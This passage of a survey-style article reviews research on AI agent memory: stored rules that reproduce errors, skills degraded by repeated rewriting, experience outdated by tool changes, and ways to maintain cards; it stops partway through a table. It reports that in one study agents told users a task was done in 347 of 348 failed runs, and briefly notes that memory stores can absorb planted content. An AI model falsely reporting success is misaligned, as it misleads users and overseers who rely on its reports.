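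A wrong program could do more damage than a wrong card, because the model can't override it. Liu and colleagues tested this risk in versions of the system that also trained the model. With a fixed library, accuracy on web search was 59.3%. When the system kept adding programs from new failures without checking them, accuracy fell to 36.3%. Accuracy was 48.8% when the system checked only that the new programs ran, and 60.3% when a stronger model also reviewed them, about one point above the fixed library.

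HASP needs control over the agent's loop, so that software can intercept an action before it happens. It also needs failures that a program can easily recognise, such as a repeated search. A mistaken assumption in a plan is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues kept the lessons they couldn't turn into programs as text, and these had small and mixed benefits.

### Training with hints, then removing them

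*Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei, 2025) uses failure lessons to produce training data. An agent first attempts 1,200 training tasks. For each failure, GPT-4o writes one to four hints of at most 120 characters. The agent then runs again with three relevant hints in its prompt, and the researchers keep the successful runs. They delete the hints from those records and train the model on what remains. The model learns to act as if it had read the hints, so it doesn't need them in its prompt.

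Most of the example hints are positive instructions, including the earlier one about opening a container.

The table shows results for Qwen-2.5 14B on 134 unseen household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and 100 shopping tasks from WebShop. Scores are averages across two prompting styles. Plain fine-tuning means training on the agent's successful runs without hints.

| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld tokens per task | WebShop score | WebShop tokens per task |
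|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 79.9% | 50,100 | 60.9 | 8,000 |
| Hints in the prompt | 82.1% | 54,000 | 67.1 | 11,100 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.5% | 50,400 | 72.1 | 4,300 |
| Training on hinted runs | 91.0% | 44,800 | 72.4 | 4,300 |

The success rate on ALFWorld rose from 79% to 91%, but half of that gain came from plain fine-tuning, which uses no failures. The other half is 15 more successes in 268 attempts, with only one training run per method. The hints may also have helped indirectly, because an agent that solves more training tasks provides more examples to learn from. On WebShop, training on hinted runs was no better than plain fine-tuning.

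The effect of hints on the smaller Qwen-2.5 7B depended heavily on the task. With hints in its prompt, its ALFWorld success rate rose from 26.5% to 71.3%, but its WebShop score fell from 28.1 to 18.5. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the hints directed the small model to the wrong product attributes or made its searches too narrow. Training the model on hinted runs raised its ALFWorld success rate to 73.9% and its WebShop score to 61.0. The 14B model solved 82% to 84% of ALFWorld tasks with one, three or six hints, but only 77% with nine.

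The lessons add no tokens to a trained model's prompt. On ALFWorld, the trained 14B model used 11% fewer tokens than the untrained agent and 17% fewer than the agent with hints. But with one of the two prompting styles, the trained 7B model used 39% more tokens per ALFWorld task than before training, though it solved six times as many tasks.

The preparation included running the 14B agent on all 1,200 ALFWorld tasks a second time, which took about 65 million tokens if the training tasks were as long as the test tasks. The trained model saves about 5,300 tokens per task, so it would need about 12,000 tasks to make up for that run alone, without counting the GPT-4o calls or the training itself. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and correcting a bad lesson means training again, whereas a user can edit a card in a minute.

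## When a stored rule repeats its own mistake

As *Hippo* points out, a correct result can hide flawed reasoning, so an agent can learn a wrong rule even from a successful run. The rule may then mislead the agent on one task after another. Deleting it looks like an easy cure, but by then the store also holds the records of the runs that followed it. A model that distils those records later may write the same advice again. Correct advice is also at risk, because a model that keeps rewriting its rules tends to drop the details that made them useful. (A correct rule can also go out of date, which is a separate problem.)

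### Agents copy the runs they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents that store whole past runs instead of cards. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. In all three, the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, which the paper calls experience-following. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and the new run goes into the store as well.

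Each agent started with 100 or 180 example runs. The table shows its success rate under four rules for adding more, mostly with GPT-4o-mini.

| Runs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model judges good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that pass a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

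Storing every run gave worse results than adding no runs to the starting memory. Letting a model judge which runs to store helped a lot on hospital records, but the driving agent did worse than it had with its starting memory alone. To see how much stored errors contributed, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks with correct outputs in place of its own. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every run or relied on a model's judgment, but closed when it stored only checked runs.

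They also tried deleting any stored run if the later runs that used it did badly on average. With reliable checks, this raised accuracy on hospital records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a model as the judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes threw out good examples. The same method would work for cards, and it needs no extra model calls if a program already scores the tasks.

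### How a deleted rule returns

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a further problem, which they call error reproduction, in agents that store rules as well as runs. A faulty rule shapes a run, the software stores the run, and a model distils a new rule from it with the same fault. Unlike ordinary reuse of a bad rule, error reproduction can continue after someone deletes the original rule.

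Suppose an agent in a simulated household has 50 steps to heat some food. In its first run, it opens six cabinets before it notices the microwave on the counter, then heats a potato and succeeds. The distilling model writes the rule "To heat food, first search the cabinets for the microwave." On the next task, the agent follows the rule and searches the cabinets, finds nothing, then goes to the counter and heats a tomato. The software stores this run as a success too.

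A person spots the bad rule and deletes it. In the next round of distillation, the model processes the tomato run, in which the agent searched the cabinets and then succeeded. The record doesn't show that the search came from a rule, so the model writes the same advice in new words. When the agent follows that advice in a kitchen with more cabinets and drawers, it runs out of steps.

For a single round of distillation, Wang and colleagues split the chance of this into three factors:

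P(a faulty rule produces a stored faulty successor) = q × α × η.

Here q is the chance that the model reads at least one run made under a faulty rule, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that the system stores that rule. If these are 50%, 40% and 90%, their product is 18%. The formula follows from the definitions and doesn't predict how often errors recur in practice, but each of its three terms is a place to intervene. Lowering q may be the easiest. If the software logs which rules were in the prompt during each run, then when someone deletes a rule, it can exclude the runs made under that rule from later distillation.

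The evidence that stored rules pass their mistakes on to later rules is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were flagged more often than other rules, by as much as 55 points with the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. But a rule could be flagged after only three retrievals, and the published figures don't include the number of rules in each group. Task difficulty could also explain the pattern, because an old rule and its successor will both have low success rates on a group of similar hard tasks, even if neither rule is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as an association that doesn't establish a cause.

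A separate test measured the direct effect of wrong rules. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one with a mistake in the procedure. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the faulty ones. The faulty skills had none of the benefit of the correct ones, but with them the agent completed only about one task fewer than with no skills.

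### Anti-Persistence: guidance for one task only

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Anti-Persistence, that stores no rules. The system keeps the record and outcome of every run. When a new task arrives, it can have a model write guidance from related runs, and it discards that guidance after the task. The system chooses among four modes.

| Mode | Past runs retrieved | What the agent receives |
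|---|---|---|
| None | Up to five related runs | The runs themselves, with their outcomes |
| Imitation | Up to five successes | Action patterns that worked, and when they apply |
| Strategic | Up to five successes | A plan with an order of subgoals and ways to recover from trouble |
| Corrective | Up to five failures, and one success for contrast | Avoid-rules with reasons and, where helpful, the right action |

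To pick a mode, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and checks which mode each used and what reward it earned. The reward is y − λκ, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, κ is the number of extra calls that wrote guidance, and λ is normally 0.05. A success therefore earns 1 with raw runs and 0.95 with written guidance. The system then calculates a score for each mode m and takes the highest:

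score(m) = r̂(m) + c × √(ln N / nₘ).

The first term, r̂(m), is the mode's average reward on those tasks, with more similar tasks counting more and older results counting slightly less. The second term is a bonus for modes with little evidence, so that one early failure doesn't rule a mode out permanently. In it, N is the number of similar tasks found, nₘ is how many of them used mode m, and c is 0.5. If the tasks found aren't similar enough, the system uses the mode with the best results overall. It also picks a mode at random one time in ten.

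The paper illustrates the choice with a made-up example in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The example sets λ to 0.2 to make the cost visible.

| Mode | Similar tasks that used it | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Strategic | 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

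In corrective mode, which wins here, the model reads three failures. In the first, the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. In the second, it put a potato on the table before heating it. In the third, it searched cabinets and drawers for a microwave that the opening description had already listed. The model writes a rule for avoiding each mistake, and the agent finishes in six steps. The system then stores the run and its outcome but discards the three rules.

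Anti-Persistence guarantees only that no later task reads the temporary guidance itself. The guidance still shapes the run, and the run stays in memory, so an error can return through the stored run. If a search of the cabinets had succeeded, imitation mode could copy it from the record just as a distilling model would.

### Results in nine settings

Wang and colleagues tested three open-weight models on three benchmarks: household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop and simple experiments in ScienceWorld. Each memory was built up over ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The table shows success on separate test tasks after the last round, averaged over three repetitions. The agent without memory is ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. "Rules" means any stored abstraction, including summaries and skills.

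| Model and benchmark | No memory | Stored runs | Stored rules | Runs and rules | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
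| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* fits the paper's finding that adding rules to stored runs lowered success in seven of the nine settings. But the agent with stored rules beat the agent without memory in all nine, by an average of 8.3 points, though the gain was 2.5 points or less in three of them.

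Other rule-based systems were less reliable. ExpeL, which puts its whole list of rules in the prompt, scored 7.2% on ALFWorld with Llama-4-Scout, far below the plain agent's 29.3%, but 96.7% with Gemma. AutoRefine, which scores its rules and removes the weakest every two rounds, averaged 46.7%, slightly less than rules without that scoring and pruning. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes rules differently, so the result doesn't show that pruning is useless.

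Anti-Persistence differs from stored rules in several ways. A more direct comparison varies only whether the system discards its guidance or stores it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
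| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

Discarding the stored guidance worked better every time, and helped the weakest model by far the most. But the guidance was written for one particular task, so it may have suited other tasks less well than a card meant for reuse. It also took up space in the prompt that other material could have used. Either problem could cause a loss even if no rule copied an error from an earlier one.

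Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules for WebShop before the system stored them, success with stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A fixed set gains no new rules, so the loss can't come from stored rules producing more rules like themselves. The rules probably did harm just by being in the prompt.

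The choice of mode also matters. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, Wang and colleagues compared the selector with choosing a mode at random and with using one written mode throughout. The selector did best on both ALFWorld and WebShop. The best single mode was strategic on ALFWorld and imitation on WebShop. Corrective guidance, which consists of avoid-rules, wasn't the best single mode on either benchmark. On ALFWorld, this may be because an agent that succeeds on most tasks leaves few failures to learn from, and the mode supplies nothing if it finds no failed run. The selector still chose corrective guidance for 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark.

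### Few calls, but possibly many tokens

Anti-Persistence averaged 9.3 model calls per test task, compared with 9.5 for stored runs, 10.2 for stored rules and 9.5 for the combination. The differences are larger per solved task, at 15.5 calls for Anti-Persistence, 17.8 for stored runs and 20.8 for stored rules. But Anti-Persistence needed more calls than stored runs in five of the nine settings, and its lower average comes mostly from Llama-4-Scout.

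The paper counts only calls, which are a poor measure of token use here. A model writes a short stored card once, while Anti-Persistence goes back to long records for every task. Suppose a past run takes 3,000 tokens and the new task takes 12 turns. With the same token weights as in the REM experiments, token use, measured in fresh input tokens, is roughly as follows.

| Text supplied | Cost |
|---|---|
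| One stored card of 200 tokens | 470 |
| 1,000 tokens of guidance, newly written from five runs | 22,350 |
| Five past runs, placed in the prompt directly | 35,250 |

Writing the card adds about 4,000 tokens the first time. Even so, fresh guidance would use about five times as many tokens as a card used only once, and nearly fifty times as many as each later use of that card. The guidance would have to save several turns to make up for those extra tokens. Anti-Persistence is therefore better suited to a budget that limits calls than to one that limits tokens.

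### What thirty rewrites do to a good skill

Many systems edit their stored text instead of discarding it. ConMem, for example, uses a model to merge overlapping cards, and IBM's system does the same with tips. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what such editing does when nothing checks the result. Six models each rewrote expert-written skills thirty times, with an instruction to find problems and improve the text but without seeing any tasks, runs or scores. Each model then worked as an agent with its own rewritten skills.

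On the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, the average success rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite of the skills, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. All six models ended 10.3 to 23.0 points below where they started. The loss is too consistent to be chance. GPT-5.6-Luna ran the benchmark sixteen times with the original skills and sixteen times with the final versions, and the final versions did worse in every pairing. On logic questions, thirty rewrites removed the skills' entire benefit. On medical calculations, accuracy ended at 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models reached without any skill.

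To explain the loss, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic, without the expert's text, to see what it would write on its own. They then split each expert skill into items, such as a list entry or a block of code, and checked which survived. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills remained, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models lost most of what only the expert had supplied, and that material seldom came back.

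Restoring the lost items recovered much of the loss. In the table, "unfamiliar" items are those that appeared in none of the model's own ten skills.

| Skill | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Unfamiliar items restored | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| Other lost items restored | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
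| All lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring unfamiliar items recovered twice as much as restoring the others. However, the published loss rates imply there were about 1.8 times as many unfamiliar items, so this test alone doesn't show that each one was worth more. In a second test that avoids this problem, Guo and colleagues deleted equal numbers of words, nearly a quarter of each original skill, and ran two models. Removing unfamiliar items lowered success by 4.6 points on average, while removing other items raised it by 0.6. Each version ran only once per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it agrees with the restoration results.

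These were expert documents averaging 965 words, and few card systems will rewrite a card thirty times. But about half the SkillsBench loss came with the first rewrite. Also, the most useful part of a card may be a detail the model didn't know before the run, such as a field's exact name or an unusual order of steps. A rewrite drops this kind of detail first, and a merged card can look tidier without it.

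### Lessons that lose their triggers

Lessons from agents' own runs deteriorate in a similar way. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it had solved without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved all 19.

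Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the fall, since some of those successes were probably lucky. A repeat on 33 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. With memory, average accuracy fell from 55.1% after one round of updates to 38.5% after ten.

Using a stronger model or giving it more control over its memory doesn't prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%. GLM 5.2 rose from 22% to 44% and fell back to 22%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and ended at 18%. The peak scores somewhat overstate the improvement because they were picked afterwards, but three of the four models ended no better than they had scored without memory.

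Some stored entries lost the details needed to apply them. In a summary of *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang describes a lesson about recolouring the largest object in a puzzle. The first version named size as the property to compare, but after 50 rewrites the lesson referred only to some numeric attribute, so a reader could no longer tell which one to use. Another entry had lost the condition for when its advice applied. It recommended a heat source for tasks that change the state of a substance, although many such tasks require cooling.

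Keeping the original runs guards against a stored rule repeating its mistake, because a model can go back to them. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory, 73% with all the raw runs in its prompt, and 68% with the routines from Agent Workflow Memory. But raw runs take a lot of compute to read, and *Hippo* reports that accumulating experience without consolidating it can also make an agent score lower than it would without memory.

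### Protecting or testing a rule

One way to protect a good rule is to leave its text unchanged. Guo and colleagues marked the unfamiliar items in each original skill and added a short note asking the agent to follow them as written. Success on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points on average, with gains ranging from 1.1 points (a single task) for Qwen3.8-Flash to 12.6 for GPT-5.6-Luna. They compared the marked skills only with unmarked ones, so marking other items might have helped too. Finding the items takes 21 calls per skill, and the marks and note add about 129 words to the prompt.

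A wrong rule needs to be tested, because preserving it carefully would only keep the mistake. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons often helped on tasks close to their source but did harm where they only seemed to apply, and that broad lessons did the most harm. Its system treats each lesson as a hypothesis and tests it on the kind of task it is meant for, on borderline cases and on archived older ones. It stores the lesson only if the results support it. Testing lessons before storing them also matters because a store that learns from whatever an agent reads can take in planted content. Each test needs extra runs, so testing makes sense mainly for cards that many later tasks will use.

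## When the environment changes after the card was written

A rule can pass every test before the system stores it and still fail a month later because the tool it describes has changed. The shop in the refund example might rename its "next page" field or start numbering pages from 0. Unlike a rule that was wrong from the start, this one has a record of real successes, and nothing in the card's text shows that it is out of date.

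*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from outdated experience by changing tools between an agent's first and second tasks. After a change, agents with experience of the old tools usually did worse than agents with no experience.

### Silent changes to a calendar and a task list

Xu and colleagues built small calendar, task-list and email services, each in two versions that differ in one detail. They tested every change in both directions.

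| Change | Version A | Version B | Visible in the tool's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | attendees | guests | Yes |
| Structure | end time | duration in minutes | Yes |
| Allowed values | urgent to low | p0 to p3 | Yes |
| Priority order | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Weekday numbers | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Month numbers | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Duration unit | minutes | seconds | No |

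An eighth change, to who receives an email reply by default, did no harm because the experienced agents always set that option themselves.

The agent first completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on the same version or the other one. A third group received only the second task. The services accepted requests in the old form, ignored fields they didn't recognise and returned the usual acknowledgement. If an agent listed two people under "attendees" after the field had been renamed "guests", the calendar stored an event with no participants. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five commercial services also ignored an undeclared parameter without returning an error.

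The agent could always search the current documentation and read back what the service had stored. In some tests the documentation was incomplete. For example, it defined priority as a whole number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was the highest, and the agent knew which only from the user's first request.

The table pools results from six models: Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and the Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8.

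| What changed, and where the agent could find it | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value, in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Field or value, only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Meaning of a number, only in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number, not documented | 63% | 100% | 23% |

With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done. A memory system that relies on the agent's own report would store those runs as successes.

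In the last row, where the documentation is incomplete, unchecked experience beats no experience as long as the chance that the tool has changed is below about 48%. In the third row, the limit is about 21%. In the first two rows, experience can't raise the success rate because agents already solve every task without it.

### Agents copy the call and skip the check

When only the documentation listed the right fields, agents without experience searched the documentation before their first write in every run. Agents with experience, whether valid or not, searched first in at most 6% of runs. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field and used the field anyway, because the tool had accepted it before.

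Few agents read back the stored result either. Those with out-of-date experience did so after the first write in about 30% of runs. When agents wrote the old form, success depended almost entirely on reading it back. In 350 runs with complete documentation and full tool definitions, agents wrote the old form without reading it back 184 times and failed in 183 of those runs. They wrote it and then read it back in 97 runs, and succeeded in 94.

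Models differed greatly in whether they checked their writes. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every write and lost nothing in these 350 runs. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never did, and succeeded 5%, 35% and 38% of the time. Xu and colleagues haven't established why experience stops agents from checking, though the behaviour fits the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found. The behaviour also grows with practice, as success with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

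In those tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Strategy cards are closer to the notes in another experiment, where the second task referred to something from the first, such as "my review panel". Agents without the earlier task solved only 3% to 10% of these second tasks.

| Form of memory | Valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Notes file written by the agent | 99% | 72% |
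| Three retrieved entries from the notes | 96% | 76% |
| Reusable script with notes | 91% | 61% |

Out-of-date notes did less harm than an out-of-date conversation. They were also much better than nothing, because they held information the task needed. The agents nearly always named the right people but often put them in the wrong field. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs.

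### Histories written by researchers

In many studies of agent memory, researchers write the agent's history themselves. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agent's own first task.

| Earlier task | Success after the change | Runs that read back the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 46% | 30% |
| Written by the researchers, with a check at the end | 88% | 84% |
| Written by the researchers, without the check | 58% | 17% |

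The agents copied the check along with the call. A study that used the tidy history would have measured an 11-point loss from out-of-date experience, whereas the loss with the agent's own history was 54 points. Interpreting results from author-written histories therefore requires examining the procedures those histories contain. Removing the check doesn't fully solve the problem, because success without it was still 12 points higher than with the agent's own history.

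Xu and colleagues tested whole histories rather than cards, but this result suggests an easy way to protect cards against changed tools. If agents imitate a check they see in a past run, they may also follow a line in a card that tells them to read back the stored result. TRS cards have a *check* field and REM documents have a *verify* heading, but neither was written for that purpose.

### Notices, instructions and checks

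Xu and colleagues also tried to make agents with outdated experience more careful. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of model calls.

| Added to the second task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46%, 4.0 calls | 23%, 4.8 calls |
| Version number and update notice | 50%, 3.9 calls | Not tested |
| "Read the documentation first", in the system prompt | 29%, 4.0 calls | Not tested |
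| The same instruction, in the user's request | 99%, 3.7 calls | 25%, 5.1 calls |
| Service returns the stored record after each write | 79%, 4.6 calls | Not tested |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91%, 6.5 calls | 69%, 10.6 calls |

Agents obeyed the system-prompt instruction in 98% of first tasks but only 4% of second ones, probably because they had already read the old documentation and assumed it was current. ReasoningBank puts its cards in the system prompt, so agents might also ignore a reminder there after the first task.

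Reading the documentation is the protection that uses less inference when the documentation contains the answer. When it doesn't, only reading back the result helped much, and an agent with no experience did nearly as well (63%) with half as many calls (5.1). Precautions also use extra inference when nothing has changed. When the experience was still valid, the instruction in the request raised calls from 2.9 to 3.6 per task and input tokens by 40%, and success was 100% with or without it.

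These services were small and synthetic, and the tests left out the strongest commercial models. But *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found a related weakness in models that include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent inherited six one-line memories and could look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory warned against repeating a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The agents checked that memory in about 20% of runs, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated warning. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups on the warning, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

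This matters for avoid-rules, because agents checked the same memory in 67% of runs when it contained no warning. An outdated avoid-rule also keeps the agent from taking the action that would show that the rule is outdated. For example, an agent that obeys "do not use the bulk export, it times out" won't discover that the export now works. In a later experiment, a general instruction to check any memory that limits an action the agent is considering fixed most of the bad decisions. The scenario was author-written, so the exact rates may not carry over to an agent's own cards.

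### Web skills after an upgrade

Two of the systems described earlier lose accuracy when a website changes. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) built memories on version 15.7 of GitLab, a code-hosting application, and reused them on versions 16.11 and 18.9. The old memories from systems such as Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower than memories built on the newer version. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) also tests web agents. Under changes to what the agent perceives, success fell from 41.0% to 35.2% and the average run grew from 8.5 steps to 9.4. Under changes that affect whether stored steps can run, success fell to 18.7% and the average run grew to 12.0 steps.

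Neither comparison shows whether the agents would have been better off with no memory. Soatto (2026), in *When Agent Skills Go Stale*, makes that comparison with two models in four task settings. After a change, skills that had previously helped lowered task performance by more than 10 points relative to no skill in some cases, and raised execution cost by nearly 40% in others. Sometimes the success rate held but the skill saved less work than before. Someone who monitors only success would miss that loss, which may remove the reason for using the skill on a small budget. The outcome depended on which details were out of date and whether the agent could compensate using its current observations.

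### Selective maintenance

Soatto's remedy, selective maintenance, looks for the outdated part of a skill and leaves the rest unchanged. The system receives no description of what changed in the environment. The example below is invented and assumes a refund card that names the field `next_page`.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Replay checks from successful runs | Software requests the March refunds again and looks for `next_page`. The response has a field called `cursor` instead, and each page now holds 250 records rather than 100. |
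| Find conflicts | The new field name contradicts the card. The larger pages don't, because the card works for any page size. |
| Repair | Replace the field name and keep the other advice. |
| Validate | Fetch every page with the repaired card and compare the count with the 268 refunds in the monthly summary. |
| Rebuild if needed | If the counts still differ, work out the procedure again and write a new card. |

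Maintaining the skill raised accuracy by up to 67 points and cut execution steps by up to 37%, compared with continuing to use the outdated version. Neither figure measures the gain over having no skill.

The replay needs no model calls, so routine checks take little compute. But it needs access to the live environment and can't safely repeat actions such as payments. Finding conflicts, repairing the skill and validating the repair all add work, and rebuilding a skill could take as much work as writing the original.

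*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many tokens a repair takes, at about 10,000 per skill. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, that is between 8 and 40 cents, depending on the share of output tokens, so repairing a skill may cost about as much as writing the refund card did. The paper's system, SkillGuard, separates the conditions a skill relies on, such as a package version or a web address, from incidental mentions, and checks only the conditions. Checking every address and version mentioned gave false alarms in 40% of cases where the skill still worked.

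In a set of 49 real programming skills, 22 had at least one outdated condition. SkillGuard found 12 of these and missed ten, which shows the limit of checking skills without running them. It also flagged two others, which reviewers later judged to be outdated as well. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was outdated, it made the right repair 10% of the time. That rose to 78% when they also named the failed condition. They counted a repair as right if the new value replaced the old one in the text, which doesn't prove that the skill works. None of the three repairs to login methods succeeded.

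Waiting for an error message is a poor substitute for checking whether a card is still current. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), a benchmark of skills for software projects, points out that an outdated skill may produce no error. Agents also struggle to update skills that a new release has made out of date. The best of six agents scored 69.7% on the benchmark, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

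### What to store with a card

A card is easier to check later if the system also stores the conditions it assumed, the date or version of the tool, and a test of whether the advice still works. The experiments covered each of these, though mostly with skills and notes longer than a strategy card.

| Stored item | What the experiments tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions assumed | Fan and colleagues extracted them from finished skills. | The checks found 55% of outdated real skills, and naming the failed condition made repair far easier. |
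| Date or version | Xu and colleagues added a version to the agent's notes, and Nakayashiki showed the date of the latest source record. | The version cut the loss from out-of-date notes from 27 points to 20. The date didn't clearly change what agents checked. |
| Test of the advice | Soatto replayed checks from successful runs. El Hattami and colleagues placed checks before and after each step. | Replay and repair gave the gains above. With checks at each step, old GitLab workflows scored within two points of fresh ones. |

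In El Hattami and colleagues' system, a step can hold both code and a plain-language procedure. If the code's precondition check fails, the agent follows the plain-language procedure instead, so one renamed button doesn't invalidate the whole workflow.

None of these experiments gave a short card all three items. Software can store most of this information beside the card and use it without adding input tokens. A version number might be more useful to that software than to the agent. When the tool's version no longer matches the card's, the software could run the stored test before retrieving the card again. This would limit testing to cards that may be outdated, but it would miss changes a service makes without a new version number.

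## Net benefit when tokens, calls and model size are limited

A correct, up-to-date card can still be a poor use of a small budget if the agent could have solved the task without it, or if the record of the run it came from would have helped more. *Memory Tax* found that most papers on memory systems don't check the second possibility. They compare their system with other memory systems but not with plain retrieval, which searches the old records and pastes the best matches into the prompt.

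*Memory Tax* compares memory systems with plain retrieval. The memory benefit is the share of tasks that an agent solves with a memory system but not with plain retrieval, and the memory tax is the share it solves with plain retrieval but not with the memory system. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks either way, 12 only with distilled memory and 20 only with plain retrieval. The benefit is 12 points and the tax is 20, so the net value is −8 points. The agent scores 52% with distilled memory and 60% with plain retrieval.

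Rewriting records can make a memory system perform worse, either because a detail is lost or because it is reworded so that a later search misses it. *Memory Tax* found both problems in systems that answer questions about past conversations. Searching the original records alongside the rewritten ones recovered much of the loss. This raised the score of one system, SimpleMem, from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.4% for plain retrieval alone.

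### Distilled guidance against whole past runs

For agent tasks, the *Memory Tax* experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Each system gathered experience on training tasks, and its memory stayed fixed during the test. Plain retrieval added to the prompt the two past runs whose task descriptions were most similar to the current one. Four other systems used distilled memories. Memp writes step-by-step workflows, and ReasoningBank writes short strategies. G-Memory stores general lessons and condensed runs in a layered graph and retrieves both. SkillPro keeps a pool of skills, and the agent picks one at each step.

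Each cell gives the score, then the tokens used per task in thousands.

| Benchmark | No memory | Past runs | Memp | ReasoningBank | G-Memory | SkillPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
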